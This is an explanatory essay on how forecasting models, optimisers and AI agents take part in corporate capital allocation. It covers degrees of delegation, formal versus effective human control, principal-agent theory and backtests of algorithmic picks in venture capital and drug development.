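# Algorithmic decisions in corporate portfolio management and human control of commercial choices

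## Company portfolios and the ways an algorithm can take part in decisions

A corporate portfolio is the set of businesses, projects, products and financial stakes that a company holds and funds. A food group, for example, may own a frozen-meals business and a chain of cafés, hold a minority stake in a packaging start-up and have forty product launches under way. Capital allocation means deciding how much money each part of the portfolio gets and which whole businesses to buy or sell.

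Software now takes part in portfolio management at many points, from producing sales forecasts that people read to placing orders without human review. Whether it improves a company's choices, and whether managers still control them, depends on what the software does, how much authority the company gives it, and what managers can do about a result they dislike.

### How a proposal travels through a company

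Suppose the frozen-meals division of the food group wants $10 million for a second production line. The division's managers write the proposal, since they know the plant and the retailers. The finance team at headquarters checks the figures, and an investment committee of senior executives weighs the request against others. If the sum is large enough, the board of directors votes on it. The company then releases the money, often in stages. A year or two after the line starts up, someone should compare the results with the forecast.

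For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) surveyed 115 chief financial officers of diversified Western European companies in spring 2010. Headquarters kept authority over major investments in 97 percent of the firms, and nearly all firms had a threshold above which a project needed headquarters' approval. The median threshold was €500,000, rising to €2 million among large firms and €10 million among those with the biggest capital budgets. Our production line would therefore need headquarters' approval in most companies, though a division of a very large one might approve it alone.

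The median headquarters in the survey received only 20 proposals a year, and firms approved 78 percent of them on average. Another 39 percent of yearly capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. The survey is old, and only 11.6 percent of the companies contacted replied, but it still shows that top managers delegated a large share of investment to other people well before they could delegate any of it to a language model. The fair comparison for an algorithm is therefore usually a division manager with a budget rather than an all-knowing chief executive.

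### Net present value

Nearly all the divisions in the survey attached detailed financial projections to their proposals, typically cash-flow forecasts or a net present value. Net present value (NPV) is what a project's future cash flows are worth today, minus what the project costs now:

NPV = −C + CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here C is the initial cost, CF₁ to CFₙ are the net cash flows of years 1 to n, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose the production line costs $10 million today and brings in $3 million at the end of each of the next five years, and that r is 10 percent. Those five payments are worth $2.73 million, $2.48 million, $2.25 million, $2.05 million and $1.86 million today, a total of $11.37 million. Subtracting the initial cost gives an NPV of $1.37 million, and a positive NPV is a reason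 to go ahead.

The NPV turns negative if yearly cash flow falls below about $2.64 million, only 12 percent under the forecast, and the forecast is made by the people who want the money. Half of the finance chiefs surveyed by Hoang and colleagues said that such forecasts ran higher than actual outcomes, and only about a third thought them relatively reliable. More than half put great weight on a blunt remedy, a required rate of return above the company's true cost of capital. At a required rate of 15 percent, the NPV of the production line shrinks to about $56,000. Fewer, 44 percent, put the same weight on audits after the investment, which compare forecasts with results. A company that rarely makes this comparison has little data for training or checking a forecasting algorithm.

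Companies also consider more than NPV when they allocate capital. Seventy percent of the finance chiefs rated NPV as very or highly important, but 83 percent gave that rating to headquarters' own strategic information and 79 percent to the abilities of the division's managers. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, found much the same in a larger survey of chief executives and finance chiefs. Most companies use NPV alongside the reputation of the division's manager, the timing of the cash flows and "gut feel". These considerations include some prejudice and some knowledge that nobody has written down, and a system that works only from the financial file leaves out both.

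### Portfolio choices and operating choices

Portfolio choices include buying or selling a business, funding a project and closing a product, while operating choices include setting a price, ordering stock and hiring a supplier. Operating choices are much easier to automate because they are frequent and small, and their results are visible within days. A retailer that sets a bad price on Monday can change it on Tuesday. An acquisition may come once in several years, its outcome takes years more to emerge, and nobody ever observes what would have happened without it. An algorithm's good results in pricing are therefore weak evidence that it would do well at acquisitions. Chief executives seem to make a similar distinction. Of the financial decisions that Graham and colleagues asked about, they were least likely to share or delegate mergers and acquisitions.

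Even when people make every portfolio choice, a company's operating systems can shape the options. An ordering program that keeps cutting the stock of a slow-selling product can end that product without anyone deciding to discontinue it, and a pricing program that raises one division's margins strengthens that division's case in the next budget round.

### Models that predict, programs that optimise, agents that act

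A predictive model uses data about past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as next year's sales of frozen meals or the probability that a start-up will fail. It does not determine what to do with the estimate. The finance team could replace the division's sales forecast with the model's in the NPV formula and leave the later steps unchanged.

An optimisation program searches for the best combination of choices under stated limits. It becomes useful when money is short, since a company that cannot fund every project with a positive NPV has to compare them. In its simplest form the program picks the set of projects with the highest total NPV whose total cost stays within the budget. Let the food group have $20 million and three requests:

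| Project | Cost | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Production line | $10 million | $1.4 million |
| Café refit | $12 million | $1.8 million |
| Warehouse | $8 million | $1.1 million |

The line and the refit together cost $22 million, which exceeds the budget. The refit and the warehouse use the whole budget and have a combined NPV of $2.9 million, compared with $2.5 million for the line and the warehouse. The program therefore rejects the production line, even though it is a sound project. But if the café managers have overstated the refit's NPV by $0.5 million, the line would have been the better choice, and the program has chosen wrongly despite correct arithmetic.

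An optimiser also accounts only for the aims written into it. Many executives in the European survey said their firms spread capital more evenly across divisions than financial criteria would suggest, and the leading reason was the signal an allocation sends to people inside and outside the firm. A program that only maximises NPV would undo that spreading, which could help or harm the firm.

AI agents go further and carry out the steps themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines them as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in the environment where they operate. In business, an agent is usually a language model with tools that let it read a contract, write to equipment makers, place an order and pay. The essay distinguishes agency, which depends on what the system can do and therefore on its tools, from autonomy,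 the extent to which it works without the user's involvement. A program that can only calculate but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent that has access to the bank account but asks before every step has much agency and little autonomy. A company can therefore decide what a system has access to separately from when it must ask for approval.

The three kinds can also be combined. An agent may call a predictive model, pass the forecast to an optimiser and act on the result, so an error in the forecast can carry through to a signed purchase order.

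### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding each case. Engineers have long ranked the steps towards it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such rankings back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, which they name after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For spending decisions it is more practical to ask at what point money moves. The production line looks like this under five arrangements:

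| Degree | What happens to the $10 million proposal | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | It forecasts sales and gives a likely range. The committee works out the NPV and decides. | No money moves |
| The system recommends | It ranks the line against the other requests and advises funding it. The committee decides. | No money moves |
| The system acts after approval | It prepares the order and the payment, and sends them once the committee agrees. | No money moves |
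| The system acts unless vetoed | It gives notice that the order will go out in five working days. The committee can cancel until then. | The company spends $10 million |
| The system acts alone within a mandate | It places the order and reports afterwards. | The company spends $10 million |

A mandate is a set of written limits on what a system or a manager may do. Here it might allow spending only on food-processing equipment, cap each project at $12 million, and require a halt once the year's spending passes $50 million.

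The last column shows the sharpest break in the table, between the third and fourth degrees. If the committee fails to act because it is busy, divided or on holiday, the project is blocked up to the third degree but funded from the fourth degree on. Approval and veto formally give the committee the same power over the order, but approval requires effort from those who want the project, while a veto requires it from those who oppose it.

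Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, and that a very capable agent can still operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. A company can also combine these arrangements according to the size of a purchase. It might let an agent buy alone up to $50,000 and only recommend purchases above that, much as headquarters already sets spending limits for its division managers.

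### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal or official right to make or approve a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, refuse it, stop it and replace it with another. Under the first three degrees, the committee keeps all of its formal control but may still have lost much of its effective control. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers who have stopped paying attention, and note that an agent that needs only a simple approval can carry much the same risk as one that needs none. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and scales, lists over-reliance as a danger even at Level 1, where the system has little autonomy.

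Four questions test effective control, and each needs an answer from practice.

- Can a person understand the decision? A committee member should be able to say what the $3 million a year rests on, and how far it could fall before the line stopped being worth building.
- Can a person refuse it? That takes time and standing. Five days' notice over a public holiday, or a bonus for following the system, leaves the right to refuse on paper only.
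- Can a person stop it once it is under way? Cancelling is cheap on the day of the order and expensive after the foundations are in.
- Can a person replace it with something else? Somebody must still have the data and the skill to draw up another plan. If the analysts who used to build the forecasts have left, the committee can reject the production line and have nothing to put in its place.

A system can allow one form of human control but not another. At Feng and colleagues' consultant level, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work. At their observer level, the user has only an emergency off-switch, which stops all the work without replacing any of it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, considers whether users can correct and override automatic decisions, and whether they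 can compensate for them afterwards. Compensation may be the only option left if a company has already paid a supplier.

### VITAL and the claims made for such systems

In an early and much publicised case, an algorithm reportedly had more control over investments than its formal role suggested. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund for life-science companies, announced that it had put a program called VITAL on its board (GlobeNewswire, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member*, 2014). Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on investments like the other members. Critics called it a publicity stunt. In 2017 the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, gave a different account in a Nikkei Asian Review article, reprinted in Appier's *Artificial intelligence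 gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said VITAL had "observer status", but the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without its corroboration. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* repeats the claim that VITAL had full voting power, but describes it as "really just a faster data analyst".

If Kaminskiy's version is right, the program had no vote but could block any investment as long as the directors kept to their agreement. Newer AI board members raise the same worry that an AI could have a veto even though no rule gives it one.

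In one interview, Kaminskiy also made three claims that are common when companies adopt such systems. He said that the analysis of thousands of companies had revealed good predictors of failure, that without VITAL the fund would have gone under by investing in "overhyped projects", and that the technology would support human board members without fully replacing them. The article has no figures on the companies that the fund turned down, so readers cannot tell whether VITAL screened out bad investments in particular or just reduced the number of investments.

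Showing that the system is more accurate requires comparing its forecasts with the managers' own, or with those of a simple rule, on cases the system has not seen. A more accurate forecast helps only if it leads to a better choice. Correcting the forecast of the production line's yearly cash from $3 million to $2.8 million would not change the decision, but correcting it to $2.5 million would save the company from a loss.

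Lower risk means that large losses across the whole portfolio are smaller or less frequent. Making each project safer does not guarantee this, because several projects can fail in the same year if every forecast uses the same wrong assumption about energy prices.

An organisation chart with a human name beside every approval shows only that people have formal control. Better evidence that they control decisions in practice is what the committee does when the system recommends the production line and the committee has good reason to think the forecast is wrong.

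## Economic theory of handing decisions to an algorithm

Economists studied why people delegate decisions, and what they lose by doing so, long before software could make them. Most of the theory is about shareholders, chief executives and division managers, though a few recent papers include an algorithm. All of it uses models in which each party pursues specified aims, so the results are only as reliable as the assumptions.

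### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Prediction means estimating which state will occur. Judgment is their term for working out what the risky action would be worth in each state, which takes effort because somebody has to think about every state separately.

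In a simpler version of the food group example, the production line gains $3 million if demand is strong and loses $4 million if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. The line would lose $0.5 million on average, so the committee does not build it. If the committee has a forecasting system that is right four times in five, a forecast of strong demand makes the line worth 0.8 × $3 million − 0.2 × $4 million = $1.6 million on average, and the committee should build it. Half the forecasts will be favourable, so the system adds $0.8 million on average, before its own cost. But the company now has a one-in-ten chance of losing $4 million, a risk it did not face when it never built the line.

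Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction allows people to take riskier decisions and can raise the variance of the results. A company that buys a forecasting system to reduce risk may therefore sensibly end up taking on more risk.

The $3 million and $4 million figures are judgments. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the loss includes redundancy pay or the effect of angering a supermarket that the company had promised to supply. The model assumes that somebody can make such decisions with some effort or expense. Forty product launches with three possible outcomes each require 120 of these judgments, and a busy company will be tempted to use whatever figures its accounts already contain.

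### What an incomplete objective costs

Suppose a company has 100 proposals and can carry out each in one of two ways. The right way earns $0.2 million and the wrong way loses $0.2 million. A manager who chooses correctly on 60 proposals earns 60 × $0.2 million − 40 × $0.2 million = $4 million. A system that chooses correctly on 70 earns $8 million, so ten more correct choices double the profit.

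Now suppose the system's choices also wear out staff and drive away suppliers, at a cost of $5 million that its objective doesn't include. The manager knows the people concerned and avoids those plans. After this cost, the system earns $3 million, less than the manager, but the company's reports still show a gain of $8 million from the system.

The reversal depends on the manager avoiding the omitted costs. If his choices cause them too, only the difference between his omitted costs and the system's counts, and it has to exceed $4 million to change the ranking. A more accurate system could also come out ahead again. If it were right on 73 proposals and the omitted costs stayed at $5 million, it would net $4.2 million. If the company can decline a proposal and earn nothing, and half the proposals are good, the manager earns $2 million and the system $4 million before omitted costs, so omitted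 costs of just over $2 million reverse the ranking. Real proposals also differ in size, which makes the number of right answers a poor guide to the money earned.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic account of this problem for human employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other, so the employer may do better to pay a flat salary, under which a reasonably conscientious person does some of both. That remedy does not work on an optimisation program, which gives no weight to a cost left out of its objective. The company has to put a price on the cost or write a limit into the mandate, and it must notice the omission before it can do either. The omission does no harm where measured and unmeasured results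 rise together, as when a better delivery schedule also makes the drivers' work easier, and is most dangerous where the program can improve its score at the expense of something that nobody measures.

### Real authority and the rubber stamp

Keeping the right to make the final decision often gives a committee little power to catch such errors. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

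A principal, such as an investment committee, and an agent, such as a division manager, can carry out one project from a list. At the start all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly makes no sense. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth. The committee succeeds with probability E and the manager with probability e. An informed committee picks its own favourite, worth B to the company. An uninformed committee accepts the manager's favourite, which is worth αB on average, where α measures how far the manager's interests agree with the company's. Leaving out the cost of the committee's own effort, the company expects

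EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B is $10 million, α is 0.6, and the committee learns the truth 20 percent of the time and the manager 50 percent. The company then expects $4.4 million. It funds a project in 60 percent of cases; the committee chooses the project in 20 percent of cases and the manager in 40 percent. The committee signs every approval, but the manager chose two thirds of the funded projects. The committee has good reason to defer when it is uninformed, because overruling the manager would probably lead to a worse result.

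If the committee gives up formal authority, the expected value falls to $4 million, but the manager has more reason to investigate because nobody can overrule him. If the committee's effort stays fixed, delegation is better once his chance of learning the truth passes 60 percent. This gain in initiative is one of the two main benefits of delegation in the model. The other is that people value authority and will accept a job, or lower pay, to get it.

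Neither benefit applies to software, which does not work harder or for less because a company trusts it. A company can therefore keep formal authority over a system without making it perform worse. It can still lose real authority to the system, just as it can to a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the causes of that loss, and automation tends to bring both. Gans (2017) applies the idea to machines in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides that shares its title with the paper on prediction. Under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority", he asks what happens if people's judgment gets worse as they oversee more kinds of situation, and he divides the situations between human oversight and machine authority.

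Approving every recommendation is safer in Aghion and Tirole's model than it would be with an algorithm. Their model assumes that a manager who has learned nothing admits it, because a blind recommendation could hurt him too. Software has no such stake. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), which models chief executives' use of AI, assumes instead that AI always offers an answer and that nobody knows for certain beforehand whether the answer is right. Under that assumption, a committee that approves every recommendation also approves guesses.

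In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed committee still has one useful power. If some projects would lose money and the evidence can be checked, the committee can refuse to approve a proposal until it sees proof that the project would not lose money. For the production line, that proof might be signed orders from supermarkets instead of a forecast.

They also analyse an arrangement similar to letting the agent act unless vetoed, in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. The principal steps in only when the mistake costs more than stopping the project. If cancelling the production line after the foundations are laid costs $2 million, a sensible committee will tolerate any plan that is up to $2 million worse than the alternative.

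### Why a better system can leave a company less informed

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, adds an AI to this kind of model. A principal gives the decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices match the principal's aims more closely, but the person can learn useful information about the payoffs, and will make the effort only with a good enough reason. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research (2020) describes the risk as people metaphorically falling asleep at the wheel.

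In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager's reward for one more unit of effort is (1 − E)b, where b is his gain if his favourite project goes ahead and E is the chance that a better-informed party overrules him. If the system replaces the committee as that party, E becomes the chance that the system finds the right answer. As E rises, the manager's effort changes the outcome less often, so he puts in less.

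Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage-point rise in the system's chance of learning the truth lowers the manager's chance by one percentage point, and that the two succeed or fail independently.

| System finds the truth | Manager finds the truth | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 84 percent |

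Raising the system from 20 to 50 percent leaves the company knowing less than before, and the company gains only once the system passes 80 percent. However, the manager has more time for other work. If his effort fell more slowly, this loss of knowledge would shrink or disappear. Experiments are needed to measure how much managers actually reduce their effort.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal who wants the person's effort is more likely to give that person the decision, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. A manager who cannot safely leave the matter to the system has a reason to look into it himself. These conclusions hold only if the effort is worth having. If the manager knows nothing that the system lacks, the company should give the system the decision and save his time. The conclusions also require the AI's aims to match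 the company's more closely than the manager's do, and that condition fails if the AI's objective omits $5 million of costs.

Other models favour the AI. Ferreira and Li cite one by Zhong (2025), in which the result is usually best when the AI has the final say. The best division of authority in that model depends on how many errors the last decision-maker corrects and how many new ones it introduces. The models reach different conclusions largely because Athey and colleagues focus on the person's motivation, which an argument about correcting errors can leave out.

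### Moving money between divisions

In the models so far, one person proposes and another decides. In a company with several divisions, headquarters also decides which ones go without money. Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that headquarters, unlike a bank, has control rights over all the divisions and so can move money from one project to another, which he calls winner-picking. Suppose the frozen-meals business and the cafés could each borrow $10 million on their own. Headquarters can borrow $20 million against both and put all of it into frozen meals. A bank could not do this, because the cafés would borrow from another bank if it refused to lend to them.

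Winner-picking creates value in Stein's model even if headquarters cannot raise any more outside funding, and it may work better in companies with a relatively focused strategy. There is some evidence that firms do this. According to *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, headquarters that need resources for one plant withdraw capital and labour from others, especially less productive ones, and firm-wide productivity rises. The pattern does not appear in firms with easy access to finance, which do not need to choose between plants.

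In capital allocation, an algorithm looks most useful for ranking projects, since an optimiser can compare many of them by one measure. However, the ranking still depends on the divisions' own forecasts. Given a record of forecasts and results, a system can correct for a division that has always overstated its forecasts by 20 percent. But the typical headquarters in the survey by Hoang and colleagues saw few proposals a year, so the record for any one division is short. Division managers can also learn the size of the correction and inflate their next forecast to offset it. Sales and machine data taken directly from the tills and the plant are harder to inflate, though they describe the existing business better than a proposed one.

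In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein model division managers who split their time between productive work and rent-seeking, which means improving their own bargaining position. A manager may attend conferences to improve his résumé, or keep the division's accounts so opaque that no successor could take over. Managers of weak divisions do more of this because their productive work is worth less. When a manager renegotiates, the chief executive has to match what he could get elsewhere. If the manager of a café division has an outside offer worth $500,000 to him and values running his present business at $350,000, the chief executive has to provide another $150,000 to keep him.

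Investors would want the chief executive to give a division manager any extra pay in cash. But she is their agent and has interests of her own, and she gives up less personally by approving an oversized café refit for the manager's division. Money therefore flows from strong divisions to weak ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call "socialism" in capital allocation. They expect this to be worst where divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, a study of diversified conglomerates, supports the prediction about incentives, as the problem was more pronounced where managers held small stakes in the firm. Conglomerates that later sold their unrelated divisions came to invest more like specialised competitors.

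A formula that the chief executive could not change would remove this distortion. She would have to pay the manager of the cafés in cash, as in the benchmark case of Scharfstein and Stein's model, though he would still waste time at conferences. The formula would also work only if she could not override it, and a company needs that power when the formula is wrong. If she can override it or choose its weights, managers will lobby her and anyone else who sets the weights.

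Better winner-picking can weaken managers' incentives. In *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, Brusco and Panunzi show that even a perfectly efficient transfer can do more harm than good, because managers who expect to lose the money they earn have less reason to earn it. In *The Benefit and Cost of Winner-Picking*, Gautier and Heider (2008) find that managers of losing divisions expect to lose their funds, while managers of winning divisions are tempted to rely on what the losing divisions produce. An algorithm that moves money more reliably than a committee gives both groups more reason to expect these transfers. The effect depends on managers valuing the funds under their control, so a company might reduce it by rewarding them for the cash they hand over.

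### The chief executive's private adviser

Ferreira and Li describe their paper as the first formal analysis of how AI affects corporate boards. It appeared in June 2026 as discussion paper 958 of the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics.

A chief executive works to find a deal, at a personal cost c, and then learns whether she can assess it herself. If she cannot, she can ask the board, whose help succeeds with probability 1 − η. Here η is the chance that the help distracts directors from compliance work and so destroys the gain. She can also privately ask an AI, which succeeds with a lower probability, κ. Asking the board tells the directors that the deal was beyond her. With probability π the board is tough and replaces her; otherwise it is too friendly to do so. Keeping her job is worth B to her, and a successful deal brings a bonus w. She turns to the board only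 if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

The left side represents a better chance of the bonus with some risk to her job, and the right side represents a worse chance with her job safe. Rearranging gives π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/B. The board therefore has to be friendlier for her to tell it about her problems when her private AI is better.

Ferreira and Li plot an example in which a successful deal is worth 1, η = 0.4, B = 0.048 and c = 0.02. Without AI, the best arrangement for shareholders is a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is tough half the time. With an AI that solves 20 percent of the deals that the chief executive cannot, the bonus falls to 0.033 and the probability of a tough board, π, falls to 0.28. Because half of new chief executives cannot assess their first deal, the chance of dismissal drops from 25 to 14 percent. Lower pay exactly cancels the chief executive's gain in job security. The company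 is worse off because it keeps some people whom it should replace, but the loss at these values is only about 0.1 percent, according to the paper's profit formula.

AI can also make the chief executive more capable. If it helps her with problems 50 percent harder than those she could manage alone, in addition to solving some by itself, the board becomes even friendlier, with π at 0.23. But the same formula puts profit about 9 percent above its level without AI, so shareholders can gain overall even as their board watches less closely. The plotted values are illustrations, not estimates from real companies, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

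If the board used an AI of its own to improve its advice, the chief executive would have more reason to ask for it. But if her AI solves 20 percent of her hard deals, the board's own success rate would have to rise from 60 to 92 percent to bring π back to 0.50. An AI that helped directors discover her problems independently would change nothing in the model, because under the best arrangement she already prefers to tell them.

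The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. The company cannot see or forbid the chief executive's use of AI, which is realistic for a chatbot but less so for a system that runs on company accounts. The board is better than the AI at hard problems; otherwise she would never consult the board, however friendly it was. Shareholders can choose how independent their board is, although many stock exchanges set a minimum. Asking for help makes her look less able, though a board might well think better of a chief executive who recognises a hard problem. Contracts cannot promise her severance pay, but Ferreira and Li say that allowing capped severance would not change the direction of the results.

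The same reasoning applies lower in the company. Ferreira and Li give the example of sales agents who stop reporting difficult customers to their manager once AI helps them handle those customers alone. In the food group, a division head who can ask a private system about a doubtful forecast has less reason to raise the doubt with headquarters. The theory is hard to test because companies whose chief executives take up AI tend to change much else at the same time. Ferreira and Li say that a proper test needs a change in the chief executive's own use of AI that is unrelated to other influences on the firm's productivity and governance.

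## Tests of accuracy and risk on past data

A backtest applies a decision rule to old cases as if a company had used it at the time. Researchers train a program on cases from earlier years, have it predict the outcomes of later ones, and compare the cases it ranked highest with those people chose. The test costs far less than letting the program invest real money, and it gives immediate results for projects that took years to complete.

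A program can do well on one measure and badly on another. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes, or how well they rank the cases. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match actual results. For example, about 30 percent of the projects given a 30 percent chance of success should succeed. Profit also depends on what each success and failure is worth, and risk depends on how much the results of the whole portfolio vary.

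### Venture capital

Much of the evidence on portfolio choices comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French survey and tax records on 121,936 companies from four founding years between 1998 and 2010. They trained a gradient-boosting program on the 84,583 companies from the first three years. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The program used facts that an investor could learn at a first look, such as the founder's age, education and growth plans, to predict revenue five years later. They tested it on the 37,353 companies from 2010. Venture capitalists had funded 120 of these.

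Lyonnet and Stern compared the 120 companies that investors had funded with the 120 that had the program's highest predictions. The average logarithm of revenue was 2.43 for all companies, 2.82 for the funded ones and 6.05 for the program's picks.

To convert revenue into a measure of profit, Lyonnet and Stern estimated the multiple on invested capital, which is what an investor gets back for each euro invested. Dropping the half of the funded companies with the weakest predictions raised the multiple by 40 percent. Investing only in companies with the top 1 percent of predictions raised it by nearly 200 percent, and choosing the companies with the best predictions within the investors' usual industries and locations raised it by 50 percent.

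The 40 percent gain is the most credible of these because the investors had chosen those companies and could have declined them. The larger gains assume that the other founders wanted venture capital and would have accepted ordinary terms. All three depend on estimated returns, which combine the companies' revenue with American valuations and the terms of other French deals. The program's advantage disappears if its picks would have given investors terms among the worst 8 percent, or if the investors' own picks gave them terms among the best 7 percent.

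In a discussion of the paper, Nanda (2025) pointed out that the French companies look unusually mature. About 60 percent survive to age five, compared with about 40 percent of American start-ups, and at least 35 percent have a bank loan, compared with 16 percent of American start-ups. He also asked how well the program would work on revenue itself instead of its logarithm, because venture investors look for a few enormous successes.

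This choice can change which group of companies looks more successful. Suppose ten companies each have revenue of €500,000, while in a second group of ten, nine fail and one reaches €50 million. If revenue is in thousands of euros and a failure counts as zero, the average logarithm is 6.2 for the first group and 1.1 for the second, yet the second group has ten times the revenue. Lyonnet and Stern partly address this by training other versions of the program, including one that predicts which companies reach the top 5 percent of revenue, and its picks still outperformed. When trained to predict a sale or stock-market listing, the program found only as many as the investors had. Lyonnet and Stern do not find this surprising, because investors help their companies reach such exits.

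Diag Davenport ran an earlier test on 16,054 American start-ups from leading incubators and accelerators, programmes that support young companies. LeCompte, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, reports that Davenport trained a gradient-boosting program on data from 2009–2013 and tested it on data from 2014–2016. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), about half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that their predicted returns were lower than those of readily available alternatives. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) puts the lost returns at $900 million on $9 billion of investments. Davenport calculated this loss by replacing the weak start-ups with stocks or bonds, so the estimate does not depend on finding better start-ups. The calculation leaves out fees and other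 costs.

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, object that Davenport's database, Pitchbook, describes companies as they are now, while the investors had to decide using what they knew at the time. If a successful company's profile has grown since the investment, the program has information that no investor had. Bissoto (2024) imposed strict rules on when each piece of data became available and still found a benefit. His models' choices put 55 percent more money into successes and 52 percent less into failures than an average investor of similar size did. Hindsight in the data therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole advantage, although the share of money in successful companies is not the same as a return.

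Jang and Kaplan used rarer evidence, the records of a Chicago fund that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 in depth and invested in 114. Of the companies it funded, 32 percent went on to raise more than $10 million, compared with 15 percent of those it analysed and turned down. The fund's staff could evidently tell better companies from worse ones, though the fund's money may also have helped. The staff's scores for the founding team predicted whether a company would raise its first $1 million but not whether it would pass $10 million. Their scores for product and market were better predictors of passing $10 million. This fits the French finding that graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as their effect on predicted success justified.

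The same records show how a program could become more accurate and less profitable. Sixty-three of the fund's companies raised less than $10 million each, and the typical one returned only the money the fund put in. But one of them, which had raised less than $1 million, sold for almost 70 times the fund's investment. A program that learned to look for large funding rounds would have classified it as a failure. If the fund had put equal amounts into all 89 companies for which the paper gives multiples, that sale would have produced about a quarter of the total value.

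Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, found a similar drawback among funds that had adopted data technologies such as machine learning. These funds became better at screening start-ups that resembled earlier ones, but less likely to finance the innovative companies that achieve rare major success.

### Drug approvals

Drug companies also choose which projects to continue, and regulatory approval gives them a clear measure of success. In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2017) used data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs, with more than 140 features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a success above a failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC for predicting approval was 0.78 for drugs at phase 2, the middle stage of trials on patients, and 0.81 at phase 3,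 the large final trials.

In *Predicting drug approvals*, Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021) retested the method on newer outcomes during a contest inside the drug company Novartis. The programs learned from 4,903 pairs whose outcomes were settled before 2016 and predicted the outcomes of 1,998 others. The earlier method scored 0.78 again, which is good evidence that the first result was not due to chance. Two of the more than 50 teams scored higher, with 0.88 and 0.84.

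Part of that improvement would not help a real company. Drugs fail faster than they win approval, so among drugs whose trials ended after 2018, nearly all those with a known outcome by early 2019 had failed. Both teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials. Other clues came from decisions companies had already made, such as not applying for the official generic name a drug needs. A committee deciding whether to pay for phase 3 cannot use such a clue, because it depends on the committee's own decision.

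The contest also shows how ranking and calibration can differ. Only two teams beat the earlier method on AUC, but all of the top ten beat it on log loss, which heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. A program that doubles every probability still ranks the drugs in the right order, so its AUC does not change, but a company that puts its forecasts into an NPV formula will fund trials that lose money on average. For example, if a phase 3 trial costs $60 million and approval is worth $500 million, a trial with a 10 percent chance of approval loses $10 million on average, but a doubled forecast of 20 percent makes it look like a gain of $40 million.

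Counting correct forecasts would be even less informative. Of the 1,998 pairs, 1,812 failed, so a program that always predicted failure would be right 91 percent of the time but would never find a drug worth funding. The contest also compared programs only with one another. Siah and colleagues say that companies typically start from historical approval rates and adjust them by judgment, and it is still unknown how much a program would add to that practice.

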